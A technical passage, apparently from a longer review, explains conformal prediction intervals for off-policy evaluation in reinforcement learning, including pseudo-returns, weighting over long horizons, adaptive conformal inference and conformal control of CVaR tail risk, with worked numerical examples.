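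Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) argue in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* that the weights are still sensitive to a bad outcome model, and they avoid this problem by selecting episodes. Drawing an action from the target policy for each recorded episode and keeping the episode if the two actions match can select too many risky episodes. Suppose the behavior policy takes the risky action in state 1 with probability 0.8, and the target policy takes it with probability 0.5. Of all recorded episodes, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% are risky and kept, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% are safe and kept. So 80% of the selected episodes are risky, compared with 50% under the target policy.

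Zhang and colleagues instead draw actions from a pseudo-policy, whose probabilities are proportional to the target policy's divided by the behavior policy's. Here it picks the risky action with probability 0.2. Selected risky episodes then make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of all episodes, and selected safe ones make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, matching the target policy's even split. If the share of episodes kept differs between start states, weights that depend only on the start state correct for the difference. When the behavior policy is known, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size and with any outcome model.

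A test of the method used data from a short-video platform that had run an experiment on pop-ups encouraging users to search. The company knew the behavior policy because it had designed the experiment. Four versions of the method had coverage between 89.6% and 91.0% for a target of 90%. In a hospital, the behavior policy is usually unknown, and doctors may have relied on information that is not in the records. The methods assume that doctors did not rely on such information, and no amount of recorded data is enough to fully check that assumption.

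### Why weights fail over long horizons

As in off-policy risk assessment, long episodes rarely match the target policy throughout. If 32% of actions match at each step, as above, Zhang and colleagues' selection method keeps only about 34 in 10,000 episodes after five steps. They call this the curse of horizon. Their intervals generally kept their coverage in simulations with three to five steps, but they warn that the method becomes inefficient over long horizons. Weighting all episodes instead of discarding some helps to some extent, as does averaging over repeated selections.

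Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, extend the weighted method to whole episodes. The paper sometimes describes its target as the expected reward of a policy, but its theorem covers the total reward of one new episode. The weight w(x, z) is now the average, over episodes with the same start and the same return, of the product

π(a₁ | x₁)/π_b(a₁ | x₁) × … × π(a_H | x_H)/π_b(a_H | x_H),

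where π is the target policy, π_b the behavior policy and H the number of steps.

In the test problem, a shop chooses how many items to order each day, from 0 to 10. The behavior policy orders a random amount with probability 0.4 and otherwise the best amount. If the target policy orders randomly with probability 0.15, an episode in which every order is the best one has a product of target-to-behavior probability ratios of about 450 after 20 steps and about 200,000 after 40. A rule of thumb for the effective number of episodes is the actual number divided by the average squared product, so 10,000 episodes count as about 180 at 20 steps and about 3 at 40. Averaging the products over episodes with equal returns makes the weights less extreme, but an algorithm has to learn that average from the products.

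Foffano and colleagues also changed the error measure to calibrate the lower and upper ends of the interval separately, each at level α/2, so the interval can shift up or down. A single symmetric correction keeps the interval centered on what the behavior policy would earn, so the interval has to be very wide when the target policy earns much more or less. With a horizon of 20 steps, separate calibration gave better coverage with shorter intervals. With a horizon of 40 steps, a method that estimated quantiles by reweighting, without conformal calibration, reached 90% coverage only when the two policies were nearly the same.

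The shortage of matching data affects newer models too. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) measured coverage for horizons of 2 to 10 steps. Coverage was furthest from the stated level, both above and below, on tasks where few recorded trajectories followed the target policy, and these tasks became more common as the horizon grew. The paper's intervals are for an average outcome given a patient's history, not for a single return, but any method for single returns needs the same matching data.

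### Pseudo-returns

Some processes have no natural end, such as the treatment of a chronic disease. The records stop after T steps, so nobody observes the full discounted return and there is no error to calibrate on. Gan and colleagues replace the missing part with a guess. They take k observed rewards and add a random draw from a learned return distribution for the state reached after them:

G̃ = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γ^(k−1)R_(k−1) + γ^k G̃(S_k).

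They call this a pseudo-return. It can start at any step that has k recorded steps after it, so one long trajectory supplies many of them. Using pseudo-returns also limits the curse of horizon, since each weight involves k action probabilities instead of H. With the two ordering policies above and k = 3, the average squared weight is about 1.8, so 10,000 segments have an effective sample size of about 5,500 before any other correction.

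The algorithm has these steps:

1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Learn a return distribution for every state from the training set, for example by quantile temporal-difference learning, and compute its mean v̂(s).
3. Estimate a weight for each segment of k steps. One factor corrects for the difference between states in the middle of a trajectory and the states where new episodes start. If the data come from another policy, the k action ratios are further factors.
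4. Draw a sample of segments from the calibration set with probabilities proportional to the weights, and compute their pseudo-returns.
5. Compute the errors |G̃ − v̂(s)| and take their quantile at level 1 − αξ, where ξ is a setting between 0 and 1. For a new start state s, the interval is v̂(s) plus or minus this quantile.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 B times, and keep the values that lie in at least a share 1 − ξ of the B intervals.

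The last step makes the result depend less on any one random sample. If each interval misses the return with probability at most αξ, the expected fraction of intervals that miss is at most αξ. By Markov's inequality, the probability that more than a fraction ξ miss is at most αξ/ξ = α. Drawing segments at random also reduces the dependence between neighboring segments of a trajectory, which would otherwise violate exchangeability.

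Gan and colleagues use sampling instead of weighted conformal prediction because the next episode's weight depends on its first k steps, but only its start state is known at prediction time.

### What the coverage bound guarantees

As the calibration set grows, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ E|ŵ − w| − √(2Lγ^k E[W]).

The first error term comes from the estimated weights, as in the earlier methods, and is averaged over the starting times of the segments. The second comes from the learned distribution. W is the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true return distributions in the worst state, in units of return. The factor γ^k appears because the guess is discounted more the later it enters. L is the maximum of the return's probability density, and it converts a distance in returns into a probability, because a small shift in returns changes coverage most where the density is highest.

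A larger k therefore shrinks the second term. When the data come from another policy, a larger k also adds action ratios to the weights, which makes the weights harder to estimate. The theorem does not apply to discrete returns like those in the running example, because they have no density.

The bound can be far from the actual coverage. Suppose returns are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2.5, so L = 0.16, and let W = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. Even with perfect weights and a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is only 54% at k = 1 and 67% at k = 5. Reducing the second error term to one percentage point would take 34 observed rewards.

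The guarantee is also weaker than that of split conformal prediction, where a poor model widens the interval but doesn't reduce its coverage, because the errors come from real returns. A pseudo-return contains part of the model, so calibration can't detect all of the model's mistakes. For example, suppose rewards are independent and normal with equal variance, γ is 0.8, and the learned distribution has the right mean but no spread. At k = 1, the pseudo-returns have 60% of the true standard deviation, and a nominal 90% interval contains 68% of returns. At k = 5, the interval contains 88%.

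### Experiments with pseudo-returns

In the main experiments, Gan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8 and trajectories of 30 steps. For the first problem, which has two states and normally distributed rewards, they used 400 trajectories and 20 learned quantiles. For the second, which has continuous states, they used 200 trajectories and a neural network for the quantiles. In both, the new intervals had close to 90% coverage, whether or not the data came from the target policy. Intervals read directly from the learned quantiles had too little coverage. The same held in a version of the first problem with 50 features, only one of which was affected by the agent's actions.

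The table shows the effect of k in the two-state problem for a 90% target.

| Observed rewards k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, same policy | 87% | 90% | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Interval length, same policy | 7.78 | 8.24 | 8.56 | 9.00 | 9.50 |
| Coverage, other policy | 87% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Interval length, other policy | 7.57 | 8.13 | 8.47 | 8.90 | 9.26 |

At k = 1, coverage is slightly too low, as expected if the learned distribution is too narrow. Beyond k = 3, the intervals are wider than necessary. The theorem does not predict this because it gives only a lower bound on coverage. Gan and colleagues recommend k = 2 or 3 here but have no general rule for choosing k.

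The setting ξ matters about as much. At k = 2 with data from the same policy, raising ξ from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers coverage from 95% to 90% and interval length from 10.21 to 8.24. Gan and colleagues tuned ξ with simulated trajectories long enough to include almost the whole return, which a hospital with short records could not do.

The target policies were also close to the behavior policies. In the two-state problem, the probability of leaving the first state was 0.4 under the behavior policy and 0.5 under the target policy, and the probability of leaving the second was 0.8 and 0.7. Each extra step therefore increases the average squared weight by only 4% to 6%, compared with 22% for the ordering policies above. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the behavior policy followed a trained policy 30% of the time and the target policy followed it 20%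 of the time, and both acted randomly otherwise. Coverage was again near 90%, but it varied more between runs.

In a comparison over 20 steps, Gan and colleagues found that pseudo-returns gave better coverage and shorter intervals than the method of Foffano and colleagues. However, they learned that method's weights by regression, a version Foffano and colleagues had left out of their own experiments because the weights are hard to learn this way when the policies differ greatly.

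### Average coverage and coverage from each start

All these guarantees are averages over start states. Suppose a model predicts the risky policy's mean return from each state of the running example, which is 40 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. Its error is 90 after a loss, 60 after a win and 0 in state 2. With a 75% target and many held-out episodes, the half-width is 60, so the interval is −20 to 100 in state 1 and −50 to 70 in state 2. These intervals cover 80% of returns overall, but 60% in state 1 and 100% in state 2, the same as the fixed range from 10 to 100.

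With two start states, the engineer can calibrate separately in each, which gives a half-width of 90 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Separate calibration is impractical when every patient is different, because almost no held-out episode starts from the same state as a new one. Taufiq and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee the stated coverage in every state without further assumptions. They show that their intervals approach this coverage in every state as data accumulate, if the estimated weights and quantiles of the target policy's outcomes both converge to their true values. They call the condition on the quantiles rather strong, because the data come from a different policy.

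Intervals that adapt to the start state can still be more useful than ones that ignore it. Taufiq (2024) criticizes off-policy risk assessment for ignoring it in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*. The method's bands describe outcomes over all patients together, so an interval derived from them is the same for everyone and can be needlessly wide for many.

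### When the policy changes

A conformal interval applies only to the policy that produced the calibration episodes, or to the target policy they were weighted to represent. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) gives a procedure for a controller whose outcome is a gap between groups in a cohort. The procedure freezes the prediction model and the policy, then calibrates on 100 cohorts with a 95% coverage target. The frozen policy can still react to new observations within a cohort, because its rule for doing so stays the same. After any update to the policy, the procedure requires freezing it again and collecting new cohorts.

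Selecting among policies biases a prediction interval just as it biases a CVaR estimate, and fresh episodes correct both. If 20 policies have identical, continuous error distributions and an engineer calibrates a 90% interval for each policy on 99 of its own episodes, the narrowest interval covers only about 84% of new returns on average.

For single decisions, *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) first learns a risk-averse policy, then calibrates only on held-out records in which the logged action matches that policy's choice. It weights these records to account for how likely the behavior policy was to take that action. The coverage guarantee then applies to the outcome of the action the learned policy picks. Extending this to many steps would again require records that match at every step.

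If an agent keeps learning, its policy may change before there are enough new episodes. *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026) studies this in a system that uses reinforcement learning to search for neural-network designs suited to particular hardware. Periodic recalibration lags behind the changing policy and has no guarantee in between. Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the level after every outcome:

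α_(t+1) = α_t + η(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and so widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.001. The level stays roughly between 0 and 1, which forces misses and hits to balance. After 10,000 outcomes, the share of misses is within about one percentage point of 10%, whatever the policy did.

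That guarantees coverage only as a long-run average, not for the next episode. A forecaster who repeatedly reports an infinite range nine times and then an empty range once also has 90% long-run coverage.

### How bad the misses are

If a policy crashes in 2% of episodes and its other returns are uniform between 0 and 100, the 90% interval centered on 50 runs from about 4 to 96, whether a crash returns −100 or −10,000. Only the rank of the largest errors affects the interval, not their size. CVaR at the 5% level is −39 when a crash returns −100 and about −4,000 when it returns −10,000. A high enough coverage level would include the crashes, but calibrating that interval takes many held-out episodes when crashes are rare.

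An engineer can bound the tail risk of a fixed policy by computing a confidence limit for its CVaR from held-out episodes, for example with Thomas and Learned-Miller's method. Conformal risk control instead determines how cautious a system must be to keep a loss within a limit. The original method controls the expected loss, and *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends it to optimized certainty equivalents, the family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

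Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows why this is possible. For a loss C, where higher is worse, every threshold t gives an upper bound:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ t + (1/α) E[(C − t)₊].

For any fixed t, the CVaR of an episode's loss C is at most the expectation of t + (C − t)₊/α, so keeping this expectation within a limit also keeps CVaR within it. Suppose a delivery robot has an adjustable maximum speed, and a simulator can replay each held-out episode at every setting. The engineer fixes t in advance and averages t + (C − t)₊/α over the n held-out episodes and one imaginary episode with the worst possible loss. The engineer then picks the highest maximum speed at which this average is within the limit.

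If the engineer knew the next episode's losses and used them in place of the imaginary ones, the permitted speed would be at least as high. Exchangeability would keep the next episode's expected loss at that speed within the limit. The speed actually chosen is no higher, so its expected loss is also within the limit.

The imaginary episode can add a lot to the average for tail risks. If losses range from 0 to 100, α is 0.1 and t is 10, it contributes 10 + 90/0.1 = 910 to the sum. This adds 9.1 to the average with 99 held-out episodes, and 0.91 with 999. The argument also fails if going slower ever increases the loss, for example because a slow robot blocks a crossing and gets hit. *Conformal Risk Training* lists the requirements of monotonicity (here, that going slower never increases the loss) and exchangeability as the method's main limitations.

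*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) drops exchangeability and adjusts decisions online, even when an adversary chooses the data.

The unit of calibration can be a policy instead of an episode. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) calibrates on a set of policies with known safety labels and limits the probability of approving an unsafe one. The new policy must be exchangeable with the calibration policies, so the guarantee does not cover a policy picked because it looked best.

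| Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 90% prediction interval | In what range will the next return probably fall? |
| CVaR at 5% | How bad are the worst 5% of returns on average? |
| Confidence limit for CVaR | How bad could that average be, given the limited data? |
| Setting chosen by conformal risk control | How cautious must the system be to keep its tail risk within a limit? |
| Limit on false approvals | How likely is the test to approve an unsafe policy? |

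An engineer with a fixed policy can compute a prediction interval and a confidence limit for CVaR from the same held-out episodes.
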